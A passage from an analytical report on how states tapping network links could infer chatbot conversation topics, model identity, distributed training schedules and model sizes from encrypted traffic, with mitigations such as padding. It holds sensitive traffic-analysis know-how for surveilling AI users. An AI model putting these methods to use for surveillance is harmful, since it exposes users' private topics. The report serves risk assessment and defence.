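| None | 500 | 0 | 100% |

McDonald and Bar Or ran five trials per model, which narrows the range somewhat, but the trials drew on the same questions.

The background questions may also have made the task too easy. They covered topics like rainbows and coding courses, whereas real traffic includes questions about tax evasion and fraud, whose answers might look much more like answers about money laundering. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same experiment, calls the precision figures projections limited by the data collected. It also says a government could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics such as political dissent. The experiment doesn't support that claim for a single question in a large population. It tested one narrow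 question in many wordings, and "political dissent" covers thousands of different questions.

But a state might find even 10.5% useful. About one in ten flagged conversations would be of interest, compared with one in 10,000 overall, and the police could investigate this smaller group by other means. They could also wait until someone is flagged twice. If false alarms are independent, a person who has ten ordinary conversations has about a 1 in 122,000 chance of setting off two. The classifiers also improved with more training data in an extended test with 121,111 conversations.

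Cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a state. It can collect training data by opening an ordinary account and asking questions, and it needs to store only the size and time of each record. At six bytes per record and 500 records per answer, 10 million answers take up 30 gigabytes.

### Recognizing models, agents and tasks

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to try to identify other things, including which model was responding. They sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 conversations. On prompts it hadn't seen, their classifier identified the model correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Using only the sizes, lengths and spacing of bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction), it was correct 94.2% of the time. It could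 even distinguish between two models built on the same base model.

Prompts were harder to categorize. The classifier had to choose among six types of task, such as summarizing, writing code or solving a math problem. It was right 67.4% of the time using only the answer's traffic, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. It most often confused code with math, probably because both produce long answers in steps.

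The team also recorded the traffic between a language model and groups of two to five AI agents, programs that use the model to carry out a task in several steps. From this traffic, the classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing, such as fixing software or analyzing a contract, 85% to 86% of the time. The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher figures for models, prompts and tasks than the detailed results do.

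The researchers ran freely downloadable models on their own server and recorded the traffic there, so the packets hadn't crossed a busy network. Despite the paper's title, none of the traffic came from a commercial cloud service. The researchers also assumed that the observer had already separated each conversation from all other traffic.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial service, using 50 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, each set up for a purpose such as drawing diagrams or searching the medical literature. A version that calls an outside service, waits and then sends an image leaves a very different traffic trace from one that only writes text. Their classifier identified which version was in use with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They assumed that the user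 was talking to one version at a time and doing nothing else online.

Accuracy fell in both studies when conditions changed, though seldom to the level of guessing:

| What changed | What the classifier identified | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around each prompt | Model | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| A different setting for the randomness of answers | Model | 93.2% | 75.0% to 88.8% |
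| 20 possible models instead of 5 | Model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Agents organized differently from those in the training data | Group task | 83.0% | 52.0% |
| Only one agent's traffic visible | Group task | 85% to 86% | 66.5% to 78.0% |
| Users also using agents outside the known 50 | Custom ChatGPT | 0.866 | 0.848 |
| Only the traffic with ChatGPT visible, not with other sites | Custom ChatGPT | 0.866 | 0.824 |

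Some of these losses would be temporary. A state that trained its classifier on varied prompts and settings would probably lose less.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues also tried to guess users' occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the right occupational group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 67% they would have scored by always guessing managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers, who made up 33 of the 49. The first guess was right 46% of the time, against 27% for always guessing "manager", which is better evidence that the method works. But the participants only listed the agents they would use, and the researchers added simulated errors instead of recording the participants' traffic.

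### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several others declined or didn't reply. All the Whisper Leak scores above predate these fixes.

The usual fix is random padding: the provider adds a piece of random text of varying length to each message. On GPT-4o-mini, hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers also tried two other measures on recordings of OpenAI's version of the model:

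- Grouping five tokens into each message lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. It worked much better for most other models they tried, but Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time and still scored 99%.
- Mixing in fake packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3%, at the cost of sending two to three times as much data.

Even a drop of four or five points matters a great deal when the target is rare. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4% had a precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, or about 42 false alarms for each correct flag. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its padded service too low for a practical attack. That seems reasonable for mass surveillance with 2025 classifiers, though a better classifier could change this.

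Padding added by a model provider may not protect an answer all the way to the user. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots grouped and padded their answers so thoroughly that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. But many companies build their own chatbots on the same models, and their servers unpack the protected answer and often pass it to the user token by token. On one such chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, a classifier identified which of ten medical topics was being discussed 92.0% of the time, and which of ten legal topics 89.2% of the time. A hospital that builds a chatbot on a foreign model could therefore expose the topics of its patients' conversations between its server and their phones.

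Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried to recover the conversations themselves. They searched a database of their own queries for traces similar to the victim's and had a language model write text that fitted the victim's trace. They report recovering about 70% of the information on average. It would be safer to treat this as recovering the gist, because the test conversations came from structured medical and legal data, which made them easier to guess than free conversation, and a reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning.

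Customers can also turn the protection off. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, explains that padding is on by default but developers can disable it to save bandwidth "if you trust the network links". A developer whose traffic crosses a host state's carrier should leave padding on. Turning off streaming would remove most of the pattern, leaving mainly the answer's total length and the time it took, but users would have to wait for the complete answer.

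### What a host state could see from each position

A national carrier is in almost the same position as the observer in these experiments. It sees each subscriber's connection separately, can recognize the chatbot from the internet address or server name, and knows who pays the bill. The results should therefore apply fairly well to a carrier, though less well when a family or office shares a connection or the user has other pages open. The data center can be in another country, because the carrier still sees its own subscribers' traffic.

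If users connect directly to the data center, the state may also be able to distinguish separate connections from a tap near it. The state could classify those too, but it would have only an internet address for a user abroad and would miss that user's traffic with other websites. Many large services instead end the user's connection at a front-end server closer to the user, as Google did in 2013, and carry the data onward over their own links.

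On such an inter-site link, IPsec or MACsec hides which packet belongs to which user. None of the research teams recorded a link like this, so whether anyone could separate the conversations is a matter of calculation. Suppose 5,000 answers are streaming at once, each in 50 pieces a second, and each piece gets its own packet. The link carries 250,000 of these packets a second. The next piece of a particular answer should come 20 milliseconds after the last, but delays may shift it by up to 2 milliseconds either way:

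250,000 packets per second × 0.004 seconds = 1,000 possible packets

The observer would have about 1,000 candidates for each next piece of an answer, so nine steps would give 10²⁷ possible sequences. Packet sizes would rule out some of these, but many packets are the same size because most tokens are only a few letters long. Whisper Leak needs the sequence of a single answer, which the observer couldn't find here.

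*Whistledown* (2025), which describes a privacy system for chatbots, similarly says that a gateway combining several users' traffic should reduce some of these risks, but that full protection would also need padding and constant processing times.

Mixing works only if there is enough traffic. With five answers at a time instead of 5,000, the same calculation gives one candidate per step, and the observer could follow each answer quite easily. That might happen at a new site with few users, or if a ministry had its own encrypted tunnel to the provider. Padding the answers before they enter the tunnel would help in both cases.

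Someone watching a busy link can still see how heavily people use the service and when, and might also be able to tell when the provider has switched to a new model. In the tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the size of the smallest burst in an answer hardly varied for any one model, but took eight different values across the ten models. If most users moved to a new model overnight, the mix of packet sizes on the link could change visibly, even if no single conversation stood out. This is an inference, and such a change would be harder to see if the provider padded its answers.

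| What the state wants to know | The user's own line | Direct connections near the data center | Busy IPsec or MACsec link | Link with optical-layer encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a question | Often, with many false alarms for rare topics | The same, but without a name for foreign users | Probably not | No |
| Which model is answering | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if most users have the same one | No |
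| Which custom agent someone uses | Usually | Usually, slightly less accurately | Probably not | No |
| Task of a group of agents | Often, if the agents call a model elsewhere | Often, for the same agents | Probably not | No |
| Total use of the service | One subscriber at a time | Yes, for direct connections | Yes | No |

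## Training across several sites: what the traffic pattern could reveal

A training run that stays on one campus may send very little over long-distance fiber. Its chips exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, but that traffic never reaches a landing station. The training data is the main thing that has to come from outside. If the run uses 40 trillion tokens of text at about four bytes each, that is 160 terabytes, which a link of one terabit per second could deliver in 21 minutes, possibly weeks before the run begins. A host state would probably learn more about such a run from the campus's electricity use than from cable traffic.

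When several sites train one model together, they have to keep exchanging data over the links between them. Thousands of chatbot conversations are hard to tell apart on such a link, but a training run is a single program that sends very large amounts of data on a regular schedule.

### Four ways of keeping the sites in step

Usually each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, each site has a gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust the weights. The sites average their gradients so that their copies stay identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits per number, its gradients come to about 810 gigabytes, and a step takes about 6.2 seconds. Each group of chips with its own copy therefore sends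 and receives about 131 gigabytes per second, or just over one terabit per second in each direction.

DiLoCo makes the exchange much rarer. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, H, and then sends the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now:

update from one site = weights at the last exchange − weights after H more steps

The sites average these differences, adjust the shared model, and start the next round from the result. The update has one number per weight however many steps it covers, so increasing H, the number of steps between exchanges, makes the bursts less frequent but not smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H but leaves the peak unchanged.

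Streaming DiLoCo lowers peak traffic between sites by splitting the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The chips can keep working while a fragment is in transit.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program called the syncer collects a fragment of the model from whichever sites are ready, merges the copies and sends the result back. If a site fails, the others carry on. In its experiments, Google split the model into 24 fragments. The sites exchanged one fragment at every step, and each transfer could take up to two steps.

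To compare the four methods, take a model with one trillion weights, a step of ten seconds, and two sites with a link of one terabit per second in each direction. At 4 bits per weight, a full update takes:

10¹² weights × 4 bits = 4 × 10¹² bits = 500 gigabytes, or 4 seconds on the link

At 16 bits it is four times as large: 2 terabytes, or 16 seconds.

| Method | Each site sends | How often | Time on the link | Average rate |
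|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 16 bits | 2 terabytes | Every step | 16 seconds | 1,600 gigabits per second needed |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | Every 83 minutes | 4 seconds | 0.8 gigabits per second |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 500, 24 fragments, 4 bits | 21 gigabytes | Every 3.5 minutes | 0.17 seconds | 0.8 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 24 fragments, 4 bits | 21 gigabytes | Every step | 0.17 seconds, or spread over up to 20 | 17 gigabits per second |

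If the sites exchanged data at every step, each transfer would take longer than the step, so the link would be full around the clock and the chips would often wait. With DiLoCo, someone watching the link would see a four-second burst every 83 minutes. Streaming DiLoCo replaces that burst with 24 small ones. Decoupled DiLoCo could look like a steady flow at less than 2% of the link's capacity.

The example goes well beyond Google's published tests. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. In the blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) describes training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In the same post's simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

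Large models may also need exchanges more often than every 500 steps, which would give an observer more bursts to study. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo matched ordinary training at that interval with a model of 150 million weights. In a later test with 1.1 billion weights, other researchers found that results were slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500.

### Estimating the size of the model

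TLS, IPsec and MACsec all leave the volume of traffic visible. If an observer can isolate one full update, the estimate is simple:

number of weights = bytes in the update × 8 ÷ bits per weight

The observer doesn't know the bits per weight, and the answer depends heavily on it. A burst of 500 gigabytes could come from any of these models:

| Bits per weight | Implied number of weights |
|---|---|
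| 16 | 250 billion |
| 8 | 500 billion |
| 4 | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 2 trillion |
| 1 | 4 trillion |

The evidence on compression makes the last two rows less likely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested compression on a model with 2 billion weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 raised the error on held-out text by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%. If an observer assumes between 4 and 16 bits, their estimate of the model's size is uncertain by a factor of four. A state could narrow this range if it had watched a model being trained and the developer later published that model's size. It could then calculate the bits per weight and use that figure for the developer's next model, unless the developer had changed its method.

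Better compression would change the range. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the result, though only when fine-tuning an already trained model.

The amount of traffic each site sends also depends on the number of sites. If two sites swap updates directly, each sends one full update. If four sites are connected in a ring and use the standard averaging procedure, each sends one and a half times the size of the update. An observer who mistook the four-site ring for a two-site swap would overestimate the size of the update by 50%.

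Sending an update in fragments makes the model's size harder to infer. A 21-gigabyte burst could be a complete update for a model with 42 billion weights or one of 24 parts of an update for a model with a trillion. To tell which, the observer would have to find where the cycle of fragments starts again. In the models with 5 and 9 billion weights, the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers) would have marked that point, because it had its own fragment, which was much larger than the rest. That marker would probably disappear in a larger model. A table of 256,000 tokens with 16,384 numbers each has 4.2 billion weights, about a tenth of one fragment of a trillion-weight model.

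When transfers overlap with computation, even the edges of the bursts may vanish. The observer is then left with an average rate, which depends on four unknowns:

average rate = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ (H × length of a step)

The 17 gigabits per second in the example could equally come from a trillion-weight model with a 24-step cycle or a model half that size with a 12-step cycle.

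All of this assumes that each site has a complete copy of the model. A developer could instead put the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other. The sites would then exchange the intermediate results for every token, so the traffic would depend on how fast the run processes text and how wide the layers are. For Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 numbers per token at 16 bits each and 2.6 million tokens per second would produce about 0.7 terabits per second in each direction. An observer could not work out the number of weights by dividing this traffic by a number of bits per weight.

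### Following the schedule

The timing of the bursts is easier to use than their size, but it gives only the number of training steps between bursts multiplied by the length of a step. An interval of 83 minutes might mean 500 steps of ten seconds or 100 steps of fifty seconds. The observer could still notice changes in the interval. If it grew by a tenth while the bursts stayed the same size, the developer might have lost some chips or started giving each step more text. A 90-day run at the original interval would produce about 1,555 bursts. If the bursts stopped for good and traffic from users rose a few weeks later, a new model might explain the rise.

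A short gap in one site's bursts does not necessarily mean that the training run has stopped, because Decoupled DiLoCo continues at the other sites when one fails.

That site's return might be more visible than its absence. To rejoin after a long failure, a site copies the current weights and the optimizer's working data from a healthy site. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, puts the full working state of a training run at 8 to 16 bytes per weight. For a trillion weights, that is 8 to 16 terabytes, which would take one to two minutes to send over the link, compared with 4 seconds for an ordinary update. A site joining the run for the first time has to copy the same data. If the observer recognized these transfers, it could count the sites as they come and go.

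The direction of traffic can help an observer recognize training. Sites that train a model together send similar amounts of data both ways at nearly the same time, whereas a backup or the copying of a finished model goes mostly one way. Traffic can also be mostly one-way in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. If one site generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, new weights go one way at regular intervals and comparatively small amounts of text come back. An observer looking only for matching traffic in both directions would miss this kind of training.

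### Fairwater and the fiber it needs

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that a dedicated network connected its Fairwater data center in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, so that the two could work on the same training jobs. It also said it had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Both sites are in Microsoft's home country, so Fairwater is an example of this kind of traffic but not of exposure to a foreign government.

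The sites are roughly 1,100 kilometers apart in a straight line. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, which hardly matters when a training step lasts several seconds. The capacity of the link is therefore the main limit on how often the sites can exchange updates.

Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, estimates that capacity in a simulation. Over 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber, one wavelength could carry 52 billion update values per second at 16 bits each, or 158 billion at 5 bits. For a trillion weights, that means:

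1,000 billion ÷ 52 billion per second ≈ 19 seconds at 16 bits

1,000 billion ÷ 158 billion per second ≈ 6 seconds at 5 bits

A developer using DiLoCo would need no more than one wavelength. It would need about 20 to exchange 16-bit gradients at every step and finish each exchange within a second. A single pair of fibers can carry a few dozen such wavelengths, so a company with its own fiber, like Microsoft, can exchange gradients that quickly at every step, while a tenant with one leased channel can't. The carrier might therefore get some indication of the training method from the order for capacity before the run begins, though an order that included spare capacity for other purposes would look the same.

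Exchanging data at every training step would produce heavy traffic that pulses every few seconds, and a tap would reveal this pattern even if Microsoft's default use of MACsec between regions covers this network. With enough wavelengths, the link would go quiet between pulses, and the observer could measure each step directly.

Reddy also found that missing 2% of the exchanges raised the final error by 0.8%, which was within the margin of error. A healthy run can therefore produce an irregular traffic pattern, and a developer could even skip or delay an occasional exchange on purpose to confuse an observer. Both this result and the 5-bit figure come from a simulation of a tiny network with 22,000 weights. In early training of a language model with 70 million weights, even 1 bit per value was enough. That seems to conflict with Google's results, but Reddy's run stopped long before the model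 was finished, so Google's figures are the better guide to a complete run.

### What LLMPrism recognized from one minute of traffic

The best evidence that traffic reveals how a training job works comes from inside a cluster. Companies that rent out chips often don't know what their customers are running, which makes it hard to find the cause when a job slows down. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Huawei Cloud, built *LLMPrism* to infer what customers are running from records that network switches already collect. Each record gives the sender, receiver, start time, duration and number of bytes. The system had been running on a large commercial-scale platform since October 2024.

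LLMPrism works in four stages:

1. It puts any two chips that communicate into the same group, since chips from different jobs have no reason to exchange data. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because chips inside one server can communicate without using a switch.
2. For each pair of chips it looks at the gaps between transfers. Gaps within a training step are much shorter than gaps between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find where each step begins.
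3. It checks the sizes of the transfers within a step. Chips that hold successive layers of the model send pieces of one constant size. Chips that hold copies of the same weights send pieces of several sizes when they average their gradients.
4. It uses the end of each averaging phase to mark the end of a step and draws up a timeline for every chip.

The system found 19 separate jobs among 2,880 chips from one minute of records, and the people running the jobs confirmed the result. It also classified every pair of communicating chips correctly on five jobs with 1,024 chips each, again using one minute of records. In a test on a 1,024-chip job, its timelines differed from the software's logs by less than 0.3%.

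A carrier has far less data than LLMPrism uses. It can't distinguish individual chips, because the exchanges between them stay on the campus and an IPsec tunnel or MACsec link merges whatever leaves the site into one flow. It also lacks the map of servers that LLMPrism uses in the first stage. The third stage can't work on a merged flow because it depends on separate pairs. The second stage might, because it needs only a series of times. A carrier could apply the same kind of test to the total volume on the link and look for a repeating cycle, but Jiang and colleagues didn't try this, and two jobs on one link could easily obscure the cycle.

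The results apply much more directly to a developer that rents its chips from a local cloud company. That company runs the switches and may already keep these records. The host state could order it to hand them over, and encrypting the traffic wouldn't help, since LLMPrism doesn't use its contents.

### Telling training from inference

Other researchers want to read this kind of traffic to verify limits on training large models. If governments agreed to such limits, each would want proof that the others' data centers were only answering users' requests. Inference needs little communication between groups of chips, because each group can answer a question on its own. For Llama 3.1 405B, Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 chips takes in about 85 kilobytes of text per second during inference, compared with 131 gigabytes of gradients per second during training, about 1.5 million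 times as much. If better methods cut training traffic 10,000-fold, training would still need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much as inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured this traffic in July on two servers with two chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation, the heaviest form of inference, peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They then trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still stood out as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Their monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, so a tap on the fiber would show the shape of each burst much more precisely.

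Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the researchers' proposed limit of one megabyte per second, so a single burst of traffic doesn't prove that anyone is training. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of the weights, but they expect more difficulty with both.

These ratios apply to traffic between small groups of chips and shrink a great deal at the edge of a campus. Every group adds its own inference traffic to the total, but the whole campus needs to send only one merged update. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 62.5 generated tokens per second per chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a streamed token carries about 200 bytes of packaging. For a campus with 100,000 chips:

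100,000 × 62.5 tokens per second × 200 bytes = 1.25 gigabytes per second, or 10 gigabits per second

That is about twelve times the average rate of the DiLoCo run in the earlier example. Faster chips would widen the gap, while grouping tokens would narrow it. A carrier that looked only at daily totals could therefore miss the training. To detect it, the carrier would need to see the bursts or watch a link between sites that carries little else. Training that exchanges data at every step would still be obvious in this example, because it would produce 160 times as much traffic as the answers.

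### What the operator has to allow

The verification schemes avoid this problem by measuring inside the data center, which a host state can't do from the cables. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor runs on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable" in its present form. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting each group of chips to one megabit per second, with cameras and inspections to ensure nobody adds another connection. At that speed, sending an update of 4 bits per weight for a trillion weights would take 46 days.

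Lucid Computing proposes a looser limit of one gigabit per second for each rack of 72 chips. The operator would also have to regroup its machines, send users' requests to racks at random and admit inspectors. The company estimates that secretly training a model ten times larger than today's leading ones would take at least 350 times as much computing time. It hasn't built the system yet, and an AI model generated the analysis behind the estimate.

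The limit looks weaker against smaller models. Lucid Computing says it would still keep racks from efficiently training a model together, even one that fits in a single rack. But a trillion-weight model would fit at the low end of the company's range, needing about 8 terabytes of working memory when a rack has 13.5. A 4-bit update would pass through the connection in 67 minutes, less than the 83 minutes between exchanges. Random routing wouldn't hinder this much, because every rack would need the same merged update. The run would have to tolerate updates that arrive many steps late, and it might lose quality with hundreds of racks, since Google saw a slight decline with 16 participants. Even so, Lucid Computing's claim needs to be tested.

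Cankaya and colleagues want to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an inspector can later check the record against the operator's account of the cluster's work. They place their device behind the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, because packets at the campus boundary are already encrypted. Without the operator's help, a host state can only observe traffic outside that point, where it can see only the packets' sizes, times and directions.

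### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments measured traffic inside clusters, where the observer ran the network or had the operator's help. None tested whether the results apply to a long-distance link. The table assumes that the developer encrypts the link with TLS, IPsec or MACsec. If the developer ran encryption at the optical layer, a tap would show only a constant stream, and the entries for the inter-site link would no longer hold.

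| What a state might infer | Where it would have to watch | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips work on one job and how they divide the model | The cluster's own switches | Measured on up to 2,880 chips |
| Whether two servers are training or answering requests | The servers' own network counters | Measured on four chips |
| That distant sites are training together | Inter-site link | Plausible from regular, matching bursts; harder with small fragments |
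| When a run starts, pauses or ends | Inter-site link | Plausible, with false alarms from skipped exchanges and site failures |
| Number of weights, to within a factor of four | Inter-site link | Plausible if full updates stand out and the observer knows the method |
| Number of weights when fragments overlap with computation | Inter-site link | Unsupported without inside information |
| The training data, or how capable the model is | Any encrypted link | Unsupported |
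| Progress of a run on a single campus | Long-distance fiber | Unsupported |

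## Moving model weights abroad: what the transfer could reveal

When a developer finishes training a model, it copies the weights to data centers in every region where it will run the model for users. A host state that taps the cables into such a region could record the transfer. Good encryption would keep the weights secret, but the size and timing of the transfer might show that a new model was about to launch and roughly how big it was. The state's main difficulty would be telling this transfer apart from others, because companies move files of similar size between data centers all the time.

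### Why weights travel

Larbi and Nardini (2026) write in *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* that serving the whole world from one place slows responses for many users and leaves a single point of failure. Google's global service for Anthropic's Claude can redirect a request from an American region at capacity to a European one, but only if the European chips can load the weights quickly.

Other customers want their requests processed in a particular country or region. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, some customers can have their requests processed on chips in Europe, the United States or the UAE, and the GPT-5.6 family is available in the UAE. Copies of those models' weights must therefore be in the UAE, where state investors own most of the main carriers.

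After the first copy, a developer sends corrected versions, smaller models and replacements for lost files. Google Cloud lists 14 versions of Claude that it hasn't marked as deprecated, so a file of several terabytes arriving at one of its sites could be an old model sent to a region that needs more capacity.

### One copy across the ocean

A developer with thousands of chips abroad doesn't send the weights from home to each chip separately. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) describes how Google's internal copying service saves expensive undersea capacity by sending a file from the United States to one European site, then copying it from there to other European sites.

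The same method works inside a data center. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, gives the example of 200 machines that each need a 130-gigabyte model. Separate downloads would take 26 terabytes from the original source, but about 130 gigabytes is enough if the machines pass pieces to one another. The volume on the cable therefore doesn't show how many machines will run the model. Baseten, which runs models for other companies, copies the weights into its own storage once, when a customer deploys a model, and starts additional servers from there. A host state watching the international cable would see no further copy when the service expanded.

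However, if a staging site in the UAE received 6 terabytes and then sent 6 terabytes to each of two other countries, the UAE could infer that the site was a regional hub, and perhaps where the developer planned to offer the model. Distributing a large database would produce the same pattern.

Software usually splits the weights into many files and sends them over parallel connections. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did this while training its Composer 2 model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). All the training machines uploaded their parts at once to a shared cloud storage service, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from there, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the training site. Someone tapping a cable into one of these clusters would have seen downloads from a large cloud company, which are very common.

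### Sending only the changes

Cursor also avoided sending the whole model after each reinforcement learning step by sending only the difference from the previous version. For a model with one trillion weights, the compressed differences came to "a handful of gigabytes".

Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why about 99% of the stored weights stay identical from one reinforcement learning step to the next. The common 16-bit format bf16 has limited precision, so a weight of 0.019 changes in storage only if a step moves it by more than about 0.00007. A typical step moves it by about 0.000003, and rounding removes the change.

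In a sample setup from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full copy of the model took up 1,024 gibibytes (about 1.1 terabytes), and the average difference between versions took up 20.3 gibibytes, or 1.98% of the full size. But two released versions of a model may be thousands of training steps apart, so the difference between them could be much larger. If a developer changed the training method or the model's structure, it would have to send a full copy.

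When only the differences between versions of a model are sent, an observer can badly underestimate the model's size. At 1.98% of the full size, an update to a six-terabyte model would be 119 gigabytes. Someone who took that for a complete model at 8 bits per weight would estimate 119 billion weights instead of 6 trillion. Regular full copies would correct the mistake. Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* describes sending one every 25 steps, so that a lost or damaged difference doesn't spoil all the later ones. An observer who saw one large burst, 24 small ones and another large burst could work out the size of the full copy and the update schedule.

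### What six terabytes could be

Lucid Computing estimates that Anthropic's Claude Fable has about 6 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, and with no overhead, the transfer would take:

6 trillion × 8 bits = 48 trillion bits = 6 terabytes

48 trillion bits ÷ 400 billion bits per second = 120 seconds

The same file would take 8 minutes at 100 gigabits per second and 48 seconds at one terabit per second. Real transfers are often slower because the disks and servers at either end can't keep up with the link.

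As with training updates, an observer working backwards wouldn't know the number of bits per weight, or how much of the volume was overhead. An observed volume of 6 terabytes fits all of these models:

| Bits per weight | No overhead | 6% overhead | 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.0 trillion weights | 2.8 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| 8 | 6.0 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
| 4 | 12.0 trillion | 11.3 trillion | 10.0 trillion |

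The largest estimate is nearly five times the smallest. If the burst contained two versions of the model, or one copy for each of two sites, the true number would be lower still.

An observer who knows only how long the link was busy learns much less. In two minutes at full speed, a 100-gigabit link carries 1.5 terabytes and a one-terabit link carries 15 terabytes. At 4 to 16 bits per weight, the model could have anywhere from 0.75 trillion to 30 trillion weights.

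Coarse measurements add another error. The storage company Backblaze samples its traffic every ten minutes, and its *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (2026) shows outgoing traffic to large cloud companies swinging between 50 and 150 gigabits per second. If an observer misjudged the background by 50 gigabits per second over a ten-minute sample, the estimate would be off by 3.75 terabytes. A tap that recorded every packet would give a more accurate estimate, especially if the file had its own connection.

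The transfer may also produce no burst. According to GIXtools' *Google's scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024), Google's service tries to use bandwidth smoothly instead of finishing each transfer as fast as possible. Spread over a day, 6 terabytes would need only 0.56 gigabits per second, or 0.14% of a 400-gigabit link. A developer that limits outbound bandwidth to make theft harder might also move the weights slowly. If optical-layer encryption covered the whole line, the observer couldn't measure the transfer.

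### What the state would gain

The most valuable thing a government could infer from a transfer is probably that a release is near. It could use a few days' notice to prepare its own tests, warn a domestic competitor or trade on the news. But developers also send models abroad for internal testing or as backup copies, and may hold them there for weeks. A transfer is therefore better evidence that a model exists in a form worth copying than that it will launch soon.

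The sites that serve a model are often public knowledge. Google Cloud publishes a table of the regions where it processes requests for each model, and OpenAI names the models available in the UAE. A tap would mainly let the state learn this information before the company published it. Developers don't announce every model update, however, so a state that could recognize the transfers would learn how often a developer changes its models.

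The volume of traffic can't reveal whether the file is a model, let alone how capable the model is, how the developer trained it or what it can be used for.

### Everything else that looks like this

*A Survey of Big Data Machine Learning Applications Optimization* (2019) lists backups, replication and data migration as the standard bulk transfers between data centers. Google's copying service moves more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) on a typical day, equal to over 160,000 files of 6 terabytes each. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024) lists search indexes, ranking data and people's photos among the data it copies.

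Scientific data comes in similar quantities. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, carried 37.5 petabytes from the University of Chicago to a network hub in Indiana in 2024, all of it for projects at the Large Hadron Collider. That is equivalent to about 17 six-terabyte files a day.

Speed doesn't distinguish model weights from other large transfers either. StorageReview's *Backblaze Q4 2025 Network Stats Highlight the Growing Impact of AI* reports that Backblaze routinely handles customer transfers of 100 gigabits to one terabit per second. Customers also constantly move archives into its storage. Transfers of AI companies' own datasets may look the most like weight transfers, since AI-focused cloud companies tend to exchange very large volumes between a few fixed addresses.

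Even the NSA, which could read Yahoo's mailbox transfers, didn't know why Yahoo was moving them.

An observer can identify an encrypted download by its size if they have a list of candidate files and their sizes. *apt should use TLSv1.3 Record Padding to obscure file size metadata* (2021), a request to the developers of the Debian operating system, warns that an attacker could index the sizes of all Debian software packages and identify most downloads that way. The same method should work for open-weight models, whose file sizes are public. It wouldn't work for a closed model that nobody outside the company has seen, because the observer would have no known file sizes to compare.

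### How often an alarm would be right

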